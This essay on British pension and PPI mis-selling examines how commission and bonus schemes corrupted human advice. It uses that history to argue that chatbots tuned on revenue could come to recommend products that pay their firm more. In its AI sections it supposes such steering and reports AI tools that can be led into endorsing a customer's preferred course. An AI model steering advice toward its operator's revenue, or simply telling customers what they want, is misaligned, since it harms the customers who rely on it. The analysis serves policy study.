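# What pension and insurance mis-selling scandals suggest about commercially tuned AI advisers

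## What is mis-selling, and what is a commercially tuned AI adviser?

Mis-selling is the sale of a financial product through unsuitable advice or misleading information, whether or not anyone intended harm. The term is mainly British, and people apply it to pensions, insurance, loans, investments and bank accounts. Selling one product to very large numbers of customers for whom it is wrong is usually called mass mis-selling. In the largest British case, over payment protection insurance, firms paid £22.2 billion to more than 12 million customers between April 2011 and November 2015, according to *Financial services mis-selling* (2016), a review by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. In the United States, there has been a long dispute about how brokers and insurance agents sell annuities.

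In all of these cases the advisers were people, and they or their employers earned money when the customer bought. Many customers now ask a chatbot the same questions, and some of the firms behind the chatbots also earn money when the customer buys.

### What counts as mis-selling

"Mis-selling" has no settled legal meaning. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK regulator until 2013, acknowledged this in a note to the industry, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Advises Industry On Definition Of "Mis-Selling"* (2003). The FSA's rulebook did not contain the term, but the regulator used it for an advised sale in which the adviser had not found out enough about the customer or had recommended something unsuitable. Ten years later the FSA offered a broader wording, "a failure to deliver fair outcomes for consumers", which also covers misleading information.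 Downes (2017), in *I think I've been mis-sold a financial product, what can I do?*, a guide for the consumer group Which?, lists the complaints in everyday terms, such as that nobody explained the risks or mentioned the extra charges.

Suitability is the requirement that a recommended product fit the customer's needs, means and tolerance for risk. American securities brokers have worked under a version of it since 1939. The rule, as quoted in *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009), requires a broker to have "reasonable grounds for believing" that a recommendation suits the customer, given what the customer has disclosed. *Misselling through Agents* also uses a simpler definition in its own model, where some customers gain from a product and others lose by it, compared with their next-best option, and a mis-sale is a sale to someone who loses. By this definition, a pension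 can grow every year and still be mis-sold, if it leaves its owner worse off than the scheme she gave up for it. The extreme case is a dominated product, which is worse for the customer than an available alternative in every respect that matters.

A suitability standard allows an adviser to recommend whichever of two suitable products pays the adviser more. A fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally in the client's interest, forbids choosing a product for that reason.

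Mis-selling overlaps with fraud, but fraud requires dishonesty, and an adviser can mis-sell while believing everything in the recommendation. Under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, a prosecutor who alleges a false representation must show that the defendant made it dishonestly and meant to cause a gain or a loss.

The FSA's 2003 position was that mis-selling depends on whether the product was suitable at the time of sale, not on how it later performed. A nervous saver whose adviser put her into shares without asking about risk was therefore mis-sold, even if the shares then doubled in value. A customer who lost half his money was not mis-sold if he had understood the risk and could afford it. Performance matters later, when calculating redress, the compensation that puts mis-sold customers back where suitable advice would have left them.

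Honest error is the hardest to separate from mis-selling. The FSA's rules required advisers to take "reasonable steps". An adviser met that standard by asking the right questions, keeping a record and reaching a judgement that a competent colleague might have reached, even if the judgement turned out wrong. An adviser who forgot to ask whether the customer already had a workplace pension fell short of it, however good the intentions. The FSA gave a real example from mortgage endowments, which are investment policies that borrowers bought to pay off a home loan. Advisers had failed to establish whether the borrower would accept the risk of a shortfall at the end. In the same note, the FSA promised to apply the standards in force on the day of the sale in any past business review, in which firms re-examine old sales to find customers owed compensation.

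### Three products

A *defined-benefit* workplace pension promises an income for life, based on salary and years of service. The employer contributes to it and carries the risk that the investments perform badly. A *personal pension* is a contract between one saver and a pension company. The company invests the saver's contributions, and the eventual income depends on how much went in, how the investments performed and what the company charged. Someone who chooses a personal pension over an available defined-benefit scheme usually gives up both the promised income and the employer's contributions.

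*Payment protection insurance* (PPI) covers the repayments on a loan, credit card or mortgage for a limited time if the borrower falls ill, has an accident or loses a job. Lenders sold it alongside these products. It suits some borrowers, but the policies carried exclusions, and a self-employed borrower could pay for unemployment cover with little prospect of claiming on it.

A *variable annuity* is an American retirement product that combines investment and insurance. The buyer pays an insurer, chooses among investment funds, and can later turn the balance into a stream of income. Gains are not taxed until withdrawal. The insurer charges several layers of fees, offers guarantees for an extra fee, and normally imposes a penalty on withdrawals in the early years.

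All three are hard for a customer to judge at the point of sale, and the seller commonly had a stake in the answer. That stake was often commission, a payment that depends on a sale and usually comes from the product's provider. Commission can be part of a wider incentive scheme, which is the full set of rules linking staff pay, bonuses and job security to sales. In January 2013, the FSA's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* reported that high-risk features were common in the schemes the regulator examined at banks, building societies, insurers and investment firms, and that most firms lacked effective controls over them.

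### How an AI adviser is made

Suppose a pension provider puts a chatbot on its website. A customer of 52 has £40,000 in a former employer's scheme, which charges 0.4% a year, and a small defined-benefit pension from an earlier job. She asks whether she should transfer her old pensions to the provider, which offers a tracker fund at 0.4% and a managed fund at 0.9%. If she leaves the £40,000 where it is, the provider earns nothing. If she moves it, the provider collects about £160 in the first year from the tracker or about £360 from the managed fund. The options may well rank differently for her. The tracker costs her the same as staying put, the managed fund costs £200 a year more, and most people in her position would need a very good reason to give up the guaranteed income from a defined-benefit pension.

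The chatbot starts as a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that another company has trained on an enormous amount of text. During that training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. The same company then usually trains the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but little of the training at either stage concerns pensions.

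The provider, or a supplier working for it, may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or feedback to shape how it behaves. The examples might be a few thousand transcripts in which experienced staff handled pension questions well, and somebody has to decide what "well" means. Fine-tuning can also use a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The model writes several answers to one question, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a human rater, a second model that imitates human raters, or an event such as the customer completing a transfer.

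Other parts of the adviser work without changing the model. Software places a system prompt before the customer's question. The prompt contains the deploying firm's standing instructions, which she normally does not see, such as to be polite, to avoid discussing tax evasion and to mention the managed fund where relevant. The software also fetches product data (fund names, charges and eligibility rules). If the data cover only the provider's own funds, the chatbot has little information on which to base a recommendation of any other fund.

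Once the chatbot is running, managers track deployment metrics such as conversion (the share of conversations that end in a sale), retention and revenue per conversation. They may try two versions side by side and keep the one with the better figures.

A *commercially tuned AI adviser* is an AI system that advises customers and whose training, instructions, product list or release decisions depend partly on revenue. This broad definition does not presuppose harm. For example, a provider that drops a version of its chatbot because customers gave up halfway through conversations has tuned the chatbot commercially and probably improved it.

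An AI adviser will also make mistakes that have nothing to do with revenue. *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*, an article in the pensions trade publication mallowstreet, describes how the consultancy Aon compared human and AI advice on retirement planning. Aon gave one AI tool the same information on different occasions and got different recommendations. It also found that a customer set on a particular course could easily steer such tools into supporting it. One bad answer about the managed fund is therefore weak evidence of commercial tuning. A paired test gives better evidence. It keeps the customer's case the same, changes only which product pays the firm more, and compares the advice. Because recommendations can vary even when the information doesn't, the tester would need to run each version many times.

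### Who runs the chatbot

The provider's chatbot is a regulated firm's own adviser. It falls inside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's current financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) argues that a bank's AI may improve service, but that the bank has weak reasons to build one that helps customers leave.

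Our customer might instead ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which has no pension to sell. In the UK, general chatbots are not regulated as financial advisers, although the FCA considers that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. The distinction is awkward because regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on individual circumstances, and a general chatbot will readily produce something that looks like one for anybody who types in enough detail.

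Another kind of commercially tuned adviser is a chatbot that carries adverts or referral links, whose operator is paid when a user clicks or buys. The operator sells no pensions but has a financial stake in which one the user chooses. Mills warns that people may take such a service for neutral help while paid placement and private deals shape the answer. A comparison website at least shows a list, whereas a chatbot's reply may give no sign of which providers it left out. These categories already overlap. Banks, insurers and price comparison sites have begun to connect their services to AI platforms, and the insurer Aviva has an app inside ChatGPT.

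### How many people ask AI about money

The best UK figures on trust in AI for financial advice come from an online survey that the research firm Yonder ran for the Mills Review in April 2026. It sampled 5,026 adults who hold an everyday bank account, as 98% of adults do. About 26% rated general-purpose tools like ChatGPT completely or somewhat reliable for "financial information or advice", while 36% rated them unreliable. Among people who had already used AI for their finances, 57% rated them reliable.

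Fewer people use AI for financial services than trust it. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) found that 16% of people who do at least one money task, such as budgeting or paying bills, use AI for financial services. That group is 92% of the sample, so the 769 users are about 15% of everyone asked. Among people who had shopped for a pension in the past year, 29% had used AI to help. Only roughly 250 respondents (5%) had shopped for one, so the 29% represents some 70 people and could easily be several points out. The broader pattern looks more reliable, since AI use was also high for investing (34%) and debt advice (45%) and low for home and vehicle insurance (8% each). People use AI for the decisions they find hard, where they are also least able to check the answer.

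Most people who used AI while shopping compared its suggestion with other sources. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% did so, while between 14% and 25% followed the suggestion. Of all respondents, 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend products that benefit companies rather than themselves. Only 40% realised that they would have no formal route to recourse if investment advice from a general chatbot went wrong.

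Younger investors rely on AI more. On 24 July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers. It also reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone. The sample is small and drawn from people already interested in investing, so comparing the 56% with Yonder's 26% does not show growth.

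### The argument under examination

Commissions and pressure from sales managers corrupted human financial advice. A chatbot is subject to neither, but incentives may still corrupt its advice because the firm behind it chooses the training examples, the reward signal, the system prompt, the product list and which version stays online. If revenue guides enough of those choices, the pension provider's chatbot could come to favour the managed fund without anyone at the provider deciding that it should.

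For the comparison to hold, incentives must have caused much of the harm in the human cases, rather than a few dishonest sellers or a run of poor markets. Revenue must also be able to change a model's recommendations enough to matter, despite the firm's efforts to prevent it. Three decades of evidence, beginning with British pensions, support the first condition.

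## How did commission lead to the UK pension mis-selling of 1988 to 1994?

Until the mid-1980s, most British employees with a workplace pension had been required to join it. The business researchers Bennett and Gabriel describe these compulsory schemes, in which the employer took perhaps 4% to 6% of an employee's salary and put in about as much again. Insurers and financial advisers could not sell these employees a replacement until July 1988. Over the next six years they persuaded many teachers, nurses, miners and council workers to swap a workplace pension for a personal one that was usually worse. About 1.7 million customers eventually received compensation.

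### The new market

According to Slattery's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Regulation on the UK Retail Pensions Market* (2008), Conservative ministers worried about the future cost of the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS), which topped up the basic state pension. They also thought that employees who changed jobs lost out because their pension rights stayed with the old employer, and they preferred individuals to own their investments rather than leave them to a few hundred giant funds.

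The Social Security Act 1986 let employees leave the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS) for a personal pension. The same reforms stopped employers from making membership of their own pension schemes compulsory. The Financial Services Act 1986, which took effect in April 1988, required anyone selling investments to be authorised and follow conduct rules. A new body, the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), oversaw this system but left daily supervision to organisations run by the industry, chiefly Lautro for insurers and Fimbra for independent advisers.

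Personal pensions went on sale on 1 July 1988. The government had announced the year before that it would promote them but not control their charges. Its adverts showed people breaking out of handcuffs, chains and straitjackets. Anyone who left SERPS had a rebate of national insurance contributions, plus a bonus, paid into their new pension. Insurers had 75 products on the market by the end of August and sold 550,000 pensions in the first four months. By April 1993, 5.5 million people had left SERPS.

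Many of those people had no employer's scheme to lose, and the move could make sense for the younger ones. The scandal mainly concerned people who gave up or turned down an employer's scheme. Nobody knew at the time how many had done so.

Trade unions, actuaries and *Financial Times* journalists opposed the policy, and critics warned before the launch that salespeople on commission would talk employees out of good schemes. *The Switch to Private Pension Plans for Teachers, 1982-2002* (Griggs, 2009) describes an exchange in Parliament in March 1988. The MP John Greenway asked about employees who might give up death benefits and widows' pensions without realising it. Michael Portillo, then a junior minister, replied that the new rules obliged suppliers to give best advice, so they would have to find out whether clients had a workplace pension and explain what they might lose by leaving it.

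### What a customer gave up

Regulators later sorted the bad sales into three kinds. In an opt-out, an employee left the employer's pension scheme while staying in the job. In a non-joiner case, an employee who was eligible for the scheme took out a personal pension instead. In a transfer, the customer moved pension rights already built up, often with a former employer, into a personal pension.

All three groups gave up the promised income, and those who opted out or never joined also lost the employer's contribution, because employers with their own scheme rarely paid into anything else. Black (2002) notes in *Risk, Trust and Regulation* that low interest rates at retirement and a general rise in life expectancy directly hurt the holder of a personal pension, as a fall in the markets does.

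Insurers also took their charges early. Ryley and Virgo (1999), two lawyers who specialised in the court cases over mis-selling, report in *Mis-selling of personal pension plans* that commission and charges often used up a third or even half of what a customer paid in during the first few years. Someone who cancelled early could find that the pension had no transfer value.

In an invented example, a woman of 35 earns £15,000 and will retire at 60. For simplicity, pay and prices never change. She pays 6% of her salary (£900 a year) into her employer's pension scheme and her employer adds 8.5% (£1,275), the rates Griggs gives for teachers. Each year in the scheme adds one-sixtieth of her final salary to her annual pension, so if she stays for 25 years, she retires on £6,250 a year for life.

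Suppose she opts out and pays the same £900 a year into a personal pension. Charges take 40% of her contributions in the first two years, the rest grows at 4% a year after all later charges, and at 60 each £100 in the fund buys an income of £5 a year. Her fund reaches about £37,100 and pays her roughly £1,850 a year, which is £4,400 less than the scheme would pay. The loss of the employer's contributions accounts for about £2,760 of the gap. The loss of the guarantee accounts for another £1,540, which the employer would have had to fund to keep its promise.

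The up-front charges cost her less than £100 a year in retirement, provided she keeps paying for 25 years. If she stops after two years, she has paid in £1,800 and kept £1,080. To match the scheme, her investments would have had to grow by about 12% a year above inflation for 25 years. These figures leave out the national insurance rebate, which would narrow the gap, and the scheme's death benefits and spouse's pension, which would widen it.

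Leaving an employer's pension scheme could prove expensive within a few years. Jennifer Brown, a teacher from Dudley, left the teachers' scheme on an adviser's recommendation in about 1989. When her union took up the case four years later, the insurer Abbey Life had to pay £20,933 to put her in the position she would have been in had she stayed.

### How sellers earned their money

Under the new rules a seller had to be either an independent adviser covering the whole market or a representative selling only one company's products. Representatives, most of them in the insurers' direct sales forces, brought in about 60% of new life and pensions business in 1989. They earned all or most of their pay in commission. Independent advisers also took commission from the insurer whose product the customer bought.

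The Director General of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, objected that sellers had to act in the customer's best interests but earned commission only when they made a sale. The conflict was unusually strong for customers with workplace pensions, because the best advice was normally to buy nothing. A salesman who told a nurse to stay in the health service scheme earned no commission.

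Lautro supervised a ceiling on the commission insurers paid independent advisers. The Director General considered the ceiling a form of price-fixing, and Lautro abandoned it from January 1990. By that March, according to Lautro's figures in Slattery's thesis, average commission had reached 123% of the old maximum for independent advisers and 134% for company representatives, and by August 1993 it was 128% and 146%. Customers could not see this, because until 1995 sellers did not routinely have to disclose the actual charges, and the projections they showed customers used standard industry charges that were often lower than the real ones. Insurers competed to sign up sellers by paying them more, without having to offer savers a better pension.

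Griggs describes teachers who acted as agents for insurance companies and left leaflets in their colleagues' pigeonholes. Some companies sent salesmen out after one day's training. When the government announced the closure of 31 coal mines in 1992, miners found notices from pension salesmen under their windscreen wipers.

The paperwork should have stopped most of the bad sales. A seller had to know the customer, recommend only suitable products and give best advice. The main record was the "fact find", a form covering the customer's circumstances, finances and existing pension rights. According to Ryley and Virgo, sellers typically filled in the form incompletely or wrongly, overlooked the workplace scheme, or never explained that the employer was carrying the investment risk. The regulators had given sellers little help with what "best advice" meant in practice, and Fimbra considered the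 question too unclear to codify.

### What the files showed

Lautro and Fimbra were new in 1988. They were still hiring staff and rewriting their rules while the firms they supervised were selling pensions as fast as they could, and Fimbra was short of money almost from the start. The regulators took four years to recognise that they had a serious problem. In July 1992 Lautro told insurers that a representative should start by assuming that it was bad advice to opt out of a defined-benefit scheme, but the guidance came too late for most customers.

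In 1993 the regulators examined 735 client records of pension transfers, from a representative sample of firms, and gave each file one of four grades. The accountants KPMG then summarised the results for the SIB. More than 90% of the files lacked evidence of substantial compliance with the rules, and nearly 40% were suspect or unsatisfactory. A file counted as suspect if it contained, for example, an apparently perverse recommendation, signs that the seller had played on the customer's emotions, or an unexplained comparison that did not match the benefits of the old scheme.

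The officers did not interview customers or advisers, so a seller who gave sound advice but kept no record of it would also have failed. The 90% figure therefore measures record-keeping as much as advice. The 40% figure is closer to a measure of bad advice, but a bad file does not prove that the customer lost money. The sample contained only transfers, so it gives no failure rate for opt-outs or non-joiners.

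The SIB published the findings in December 1993 and issued tougher standards for new sales the following March. On 25 October 1994 it set out how firms must review past sales. In a written answer to Parliament that day, the Treasury minister Anthony Nelson said firms would begin with the customers most likely to have lost money and the most urgent cases, including people who had already retired or died. Anyone choosing between a workplace pension and a personal one would in future get a "reason why" letter explaining the sale. Nelson concluded that the regulatory system was sound and working effectively. The review took eight years and led to £11.8 billion in compensation.

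### Was commission to blame?

Griggs thinks commission led to the mis-selling, and quotes the journalist Will Hutton, who wrote in December 1993 that hunger for commission would always obstruct good advice. Griggs argues that no personal pension could match the teachers' scheme, and that the insurers and any competent adviser must have known it.

Much of the evidence fits the view that commission led to the mis-selling. Sellers earned money only if they recommended the move, and they recommended it to large numbers of people for whom it was wrong. Poor training alone cannot explain this, because an untrained seller with no financial stake could just as easily have told people to stay where they were, which required no paperwork.

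However, commission does not explain why the mis-selling began when it did. Insurance salespeople had worked on commission for years before 1988, but the law had given them no opportunity to draw large numbers of people out of workplace schemes. Commission rates rose after January 1990, too late to have started the boom, since 3.2 million people had already left SERPS by April 1989.

In *Personal Pensions Misselling* (*Modern Law Review*), Black and Nobles (1998) argued that the mis-selling arose because political ideology, product complexity, new regulation and industry dynamics interacted to create a risk that firms and regulators failed to see.

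Slattery's history supports much of this. Ministers treated choice as a benefit in itself and advertised personal pensions as an escape, which made a salesman's visit look like part of a public campaign. The new regulators were not ready. Once some insurers began signing up brokers and building societies as exclusive outlets, the others felt they had to do the same or lose access to customers.

The complexity of pensions protected bad sellers from losing customers. Black's 2002 paper points out that the quality of a pension becomes evident only years after the purchase, and that few people shop around. A teacher who opted out at 30, for example, might not have discovered the mistake until she was 60. Some customers also misread their documents, taking the lowest projection for a guaranteed minimum.

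The claim that firms and regulators failed to see the risk is harder to accept as it stands, because critics had described the risk precisely before the launch. Portillo's answer to Greenway suggests that ministers had heard the warning and were relying on the conduct rules to deal with it. In March 1988 those rules were not yet in force, and the bodies that would enforce them were barely running.

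The two explanations are compatible. Commission gave sellers a reason to recommend the move, and the conditions that Black and Nobles describe let them do so for years to customers who had little means of checking the advice. Commission may have had much less effect where customers could check. The Fire Brigades Union warned its members from the start, and only about 30 out of some 40,000 took a private pension. The estimate for teachers, a much larger profession, was 27,000. But this is one union's experience, and Slattery judges that warnings from unions and pension funds had no significant effect on overall sales.

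It is less clear how many sellers knew they were giving bad advice. Ryley and Virgo blame both careless advisers and advisers who wanted the commission, but the file study could not distinguish between them. A seller with a day's training and a company script may well have believed what he was saying.

### British Steel, 2017

Nearly thirty years later, advisers again persuaded thousands of industrial workers to leave a defined-benefit scheme. Tata Steel, which was in financial difficulty, separated itself from the British Steel Pension Scheme in 2017. Members had to choose between a successor scheme with smaller annual increases and the Pension Protection Fund, which takes over the schemes of failed employers and typically pays somewhat less. About 44,000 members who had not yet drawn their pensions could also take their money out. To protect them, anyone with more than £30,000 in the scheme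 was required to consult a regulated adviser first.

In the previous ten years, an average of 166 members a year had transferred out of the British Steel Pension Scheme. This time 7,834 did, taking £2.8 billion with them, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022). Most of the advisers received a fee only if the transfer went ahead. This arrangement, called contingent charging, differs from commission in that the customer pays the adviser, but an adviser who recommends staying in the scheme still earns nothing.

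The FCA told advisers in its guidance to start by assuming that a transfer would be unsuitable, yet it estimates that 79% of the members who took advice transferred. Part of that figure must reflect who sought advice, since members who were happy to stay had no need of an adviser. In its file checks, which are better evidence, the FCA classed 47% of the advice as unsuitable and 32% as unclear, leaving only about a fifth as suitable. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) later estimated the unsuitable share at 46%. The average loss was £82,600 among claims that the industry's compensation scheme resolved after advice firms had failed.

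Across the wider market for such transfers, the FCA found 17% of advice unsuitable. The British Steel rate was nearly three times as high, which contingent charging cannot explain by itself because it was a known problem in the wider market too. The steelworkers had to decide by a deadline what to do with sums averaging £365,000, and many distrusted the company. Few had ever used a financial adviser, and many of the firms that advised them had little experience of handling transfers in large numbers. As in 1988, paying sellers only when they made a sale did the most damage when a sudden change in the rules or the employer's fortunes sent inexperienced customers to firms that were unprepared for them.

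The regulator was again paying little attention to the firms giving the advice. Of an estimated 369 firms that advised the steelworkers, only five were large enough for regular contact with the FCA, and in the summer of 2017 the FCA had no figures on how many people were asking to transfer. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints against the UK's financial regulators, concluded that the FCA had been "consistently behind the curve". The Commissioner's *Summary of the Final Report* notes that the FCA's own earlier reviews had identified the conflict of interest in contingent charging. The FCA rejects the criticism, saying that it concentrated its supervision where the potential for harm was greatest and did substantial work to restrict contingent charging, which it banned in most cases in 2020. Steelworkers who thought the FCA should have been better prepared quoted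 the SIB's pensions review as a precedent in a complaint to the regulator.

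## How did sales targets and bonuses drive the mis-selling of payment protection insurance?

Most pension salesmen of the late 1980s lived on commission. The people who sold payment protection insurance (PPI) were more often employees of a bank or another lender, with a salary and a bonus that depended on sales. The lender took a very large commission, and managers used targets, bonuses and the threat of a pay cut to give staff the same interest in selling PPI as the lender had.

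### Why PPI suited lenders

Insurance against missing loan repayments can be worth having. The Competition Commission, which then investigated markets that worked badly for consumers, acknowledged in January 2009, during the UK recession, that borrowers might need such cover more than before. According to its report *PPI* (2009), the UK had over 12 million policies at the time, and customers paid about £3.8 billion in premiums in 2007.

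Lenders had the advantage of meeting the customer first. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that customers took out nearly 95% of the policies issued in 2007 at the same time as a loan, credit card or mortgage. Many did not know that other companies sold the insurance, and some thought that buying it would improve their chances of getting the loan. The Competition Commission's *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010) explains that policies were also hard to compare because their terms and pricing varied so much. Lenders therefore had little need to compete on the price or quality of their PPI, and the Commission found that they did not actively try to.

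On many personal loans, the lender added a single PPI premium to the loan and charged interest on it. The Independent reported in June 2008 that PPI could add £3,000 to a £7,500 loan. If the £3,000 were a single premium on a five-year loan at 8% a year, the monthly repayment would rise from about £152 to about £213. Over the five years, the borrower would pay about £3,650 for the insurance, more than twice the roughly £1,620 of interest on the £7,500. If she found a cheaper policy after a year, the refund terms would make switching expensive.

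Insurers paid out about 14% of PPI premiums in claims, compared with 54% for home insurance. Lenders typically took 50% to 80% of the premium as commission on loan and credit card PPI, and 40% to 65% on mortgage PPI, according to Insurance Age's *Take PPI away from credit providers says British Insurance*. The Commission estimated that in 2006 the 12 largest distributors made £1.4 billion more than their cost of capital, on premiums of £3.5 billion. It put their return on equity at 490%, according to Retail Banker International. That figure is high partly because selling insurance ties up little capital, so the £1.4 billion, or 40p in every pound of premium, is a better guide to how much customers overpaid.

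The Commission accepted that income from PPI helped to hold down the price of credit, so lenders did not keep all of the profit, and borrowers who bought the insurance subsidised those who refused it. A low payout rate shows that the cover was poor value, but it does not prove that every policy was mis-sold.

### What went wrong in the sale

Many buyers could not use the policy. The Independent described policyholders who tried to claim and found they were ineligible because they were self-employed or had a medical condition. Those whose claims succeeded usually received payments for 12 months or less, even if the loan had years left to run.

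A seller could have prevented most of these sales by asking about the customer's job and health. Sellers also gave customers the impression that the insurance was compulsory or part of the loan. The FSA found many cases in which staff had not made clear that PPI was a separate, optional product. Other staff did not state its price, and a customer who heard only one monthly figure for the loan and insurance together could not work it out.

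All of these omissions made a sale more likely. A customer who knows that the cover is optional may decline it, one who hears the price may look elsewhere, and one who is asked about her employment may learn that she can't claim. A careful seller would therefore have sold fewer policies than a careless one and earned a smaller bonus.

By June 2008 the FSA had fined 12 institutions for mis-selling PPI. In two cases that year it criticised the bonuses as well as the sales. Telephone staff at Liverpool Victoria Banking Services could earn up to two-thirds of their basic salary in incentives, and their team leaders earned more when the team sold more PPI. Advisers at the bank Alliance & Leicester received a much larger reward for selling the insurance than for selling the loan it covered.

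### Five ways to make one sale matter too much

Between September 2010 and September 2011 the FSA examined how 22 firms rewarded staff for selling investments, mortgages, life insurance and other products. It published the results in September 2012 and final guidance, largely unchanged, the following January. By the time of the review Lloyds, the largest PPI distributor, had decided to stop selling PPI, so the FSA's evidence on PPI bonuses comes from its earlier inspections and enforcement cases.

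The FSA found that 20 of the 22 firms had features in their schemes that increased the risk of mis-selling, and that the risk was significant at six. The table illustrates five of these features with invented figures.

| Feature | Example | What one more sale is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accelerator: passing a target raises the bonus on every sale in the period | £10 a policy below 50 sales a month, £20 on all of them from 50 | 49 sales earn £490 and 50 earn £1,000, so the 50th earns £510 |
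| Product gateway: no bonus until the seller meets a quota | £15 a loan, but only if at least half of borrowers buy PPI | On 40 loans, 19 PPI sales earn nothing and 20 earn £600 |
| 100% variable pay | £50 a sale and no salary | A seller with 26 sales and monthly bills of £1,500 needs four more to pay them |
| Variable salary | A missed target cuts monthly salary from £2,500 to £2,000 for nine months | The sale that meets the target saves £4,500 |
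| Larger reward for an add-on | £2 for a loan, £20 more if the borrower adds PPI | The add-on earns ten times as much as the loan |

With the accelerator, the 50th sale earns the seller 51 times as much as the 49th, although the customer needs the policy no more. One firm in the review multiplied bonuses by up to eight when staff sold enough extra insurance, and backdated the increase to the start of the month. The FSA thought it very unlikely that any firm could control the risks of such a scheme. An ordinary accelerator, which pays the higher rate only on sales above the target, has a smaller effect but still encourages staff to squeeze in sales before the month ends.

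A real PPI scheme at one lender was similar to the gateway example. Staff could earn a bonus of up to 100% of their basic salary, but only if at least half of their customers bought PPI. If the cover was useless to 60 out of every 100 borrowers, a seller who advised all of them correctly would have earned no bonus.

Variable salaries motivate advisers through the fear of losing money as well as the hope of earning more. At one firm that reset salaries every quarter, the top band paid more than three times as much as the bottom one. When the firm reviewed advisers who had been close to dropping a band, it found that several had made many sales at the end of the quarter, some to relatives. One had cut corners to rush through six sales in the last few days.

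Some sellers knew they were treating customers unfairly. At a firm that linked bonuses to the price the customer paid, the FSA listened to a recording of staff planning to overcharge someone. "This is going to make my target," the salesperson told a colleague before they rang the customer.

### Weak checks

Of the 20 firms with risky bonus schemes, 11 were not managing the risk properly, five had some shortcomings and four were managing it adequately. Most firms checked sales, but they chose which files to check in much the same way whatever the bonus rules were. They seldom looked more closely at top sellers, staff close to a target or sales made in the last week of the month.

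Penalties for bad advice were often too small to matter. One firm took away a seller's quarterly bonus if a file check found poor advice, but let the seller keep monthly bonuses that could exceed £7,000 over the same three months. Another doubled the monthly bonus of any seller with no more than one mistake on file, and counted withholding key product information as no worse a mistake than misspelling a name.

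Sales managers' bonuses often depended on the sales of the people they supervised and checked. Senior managers approved some schemes without understanding them because the rules were so complicated.

In its January 2013 guidance, the FSA allowed firms to pay for sales but asked them to work out how each scheme might encourage mis-selling, watch for suspicious patterns in individual sales and drop any feature they could not control. It also wanted firms to find out what sellers actually said to customers, because a written file was unlikely to show it. One firm already sent mystery shoppers to film their conversations with advisers, and a separate team compared each recording with the adviser's notes.

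### Lloyds

The FSA referred one of the 22 firms to its enforcement division. The FSA's successor, the FCA, later confirmed that the firm was Lloyds Banking Group. In December 2013 the FCA fined two of the group's banks, Lloyds TSB and Bank of Scotland (which also owned the Halifax brand), £28 million for failing to control the incentives they gave to branch advisers between January 2010 and March 2012. The fine would have been £35 million if the banks had not settled early.

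The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) is the fullest public account of how a British bank's bonus scheme worked. It covers Lloyds' sales of investments and "protection" products such as life insurance, critical illness cover and income protection, but not PPI. By then, Lloyds had set aside more than £6 billion to compensate PPI customers.

Lloyds aimed to roughly double its number of insurance and investment customers by 2015, mainly by selling more protection. It saw a shortage of cover among British households, but protection was also more profitable. The banks earned an average commission of £600 on a protection policy and £60 on a regular investment plan.

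Managers put the strategy into practice by awarding points for sales. At Lloyds TSB, an adviser who sold level life cover earned 150 points for every £1,000 of annual premium, multiplied by the length of the policy in years. A customer paying £420 a year for ten years earned the adviser 630 points, nearly as many as the 688 for a customer investing £5,500 a year. Persuading the insurance customer to take a 20-year policy would have doubled the points.

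The points determined an adviser's basic salary. Lloyds TSB had six salary tiers, from £18,200 to £72,600. From January 2011, the bank could demote an adviser who spent nine months below 90% of his target. The salary of an adviser in a middle tier could drop from £33,706 to £25,927, or to £18,189 if he was moved down two tiers, for at least nine months. In 2011 the bank demoted 143 Lloyds TSB advisers, about one in seven.

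Points also determined the bonus, which the bank's guidance called a "champagne bonus". A middle-tier adviser who reached 99% of his three-month target received nothing. At 100% he received £420 for the month, and if he had also sold enough of each kind of product, he could qualify for a further bonus that raised the total to about £980. These quotas required 1.5 to 2 times as many protection sales as savings and investment sales. Each additional 1% of target added at least 1% of his monthly salary, without a cap, and one middle-tier adviser earned a bonus of £6,389 in a single month. Advisers could check their sales every day, so they knew when selling to one more customer would earn them a bonus.

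To receive a bonus or a promotion, an adviser had to pass a "risk gateway", the main safeguard against bad advice. Lloyds TSB gave advisers penalty points on ten measures, and anyone with 75 or more failed. Until July 2011, bad advice could add no more than 25 points, so an adviser could fail every file check and still pass the gateway. Low sales could add as many as 40. An adviser with penalty points for complaints and bad advice could therefore still qualify for a bonus by selling more, even if the extra sales were also unsuitable.

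During the period, 229 Lloyds TSB advisers received a bonus at least once when every sale of theirs that the bank had checked was unsuitable or potentially unsuitable. The bank checked so few files that a single failed check could produce a 100% failure rate, so the figure is weaker evidence of bad advice than it appears. But it does show that the bank knew little about the advice it was rewarding.

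Lloyds had also been warned in 2003, when the FSA fined Lloyds TSB £1.9 million after pressure to meet targets contributed to unsuitable sales of high-income bonds. The bank abolished automatic demotion in 2004, after an internal review of whether it was treating customers fairly. It brought back a milder form in 2011 without anyone considering why the earlier one had been abolished.

It is uncertain how much harm the scheme caused. After the regulator's visit, Halifax looked at 31 advisers who were about to drop a salary tier in May 2011 but avoided it through better sales in June. It had concerns about four. The worst case was an adviser who also owed the bank nearly £5,000 in bonuses paid in advance. In the last week of the quarter, he sold expensive life and critical illness cover to himself and his wife. The review found no such problem with the other 27, so most advisers under this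 pressure may just have worked harder.

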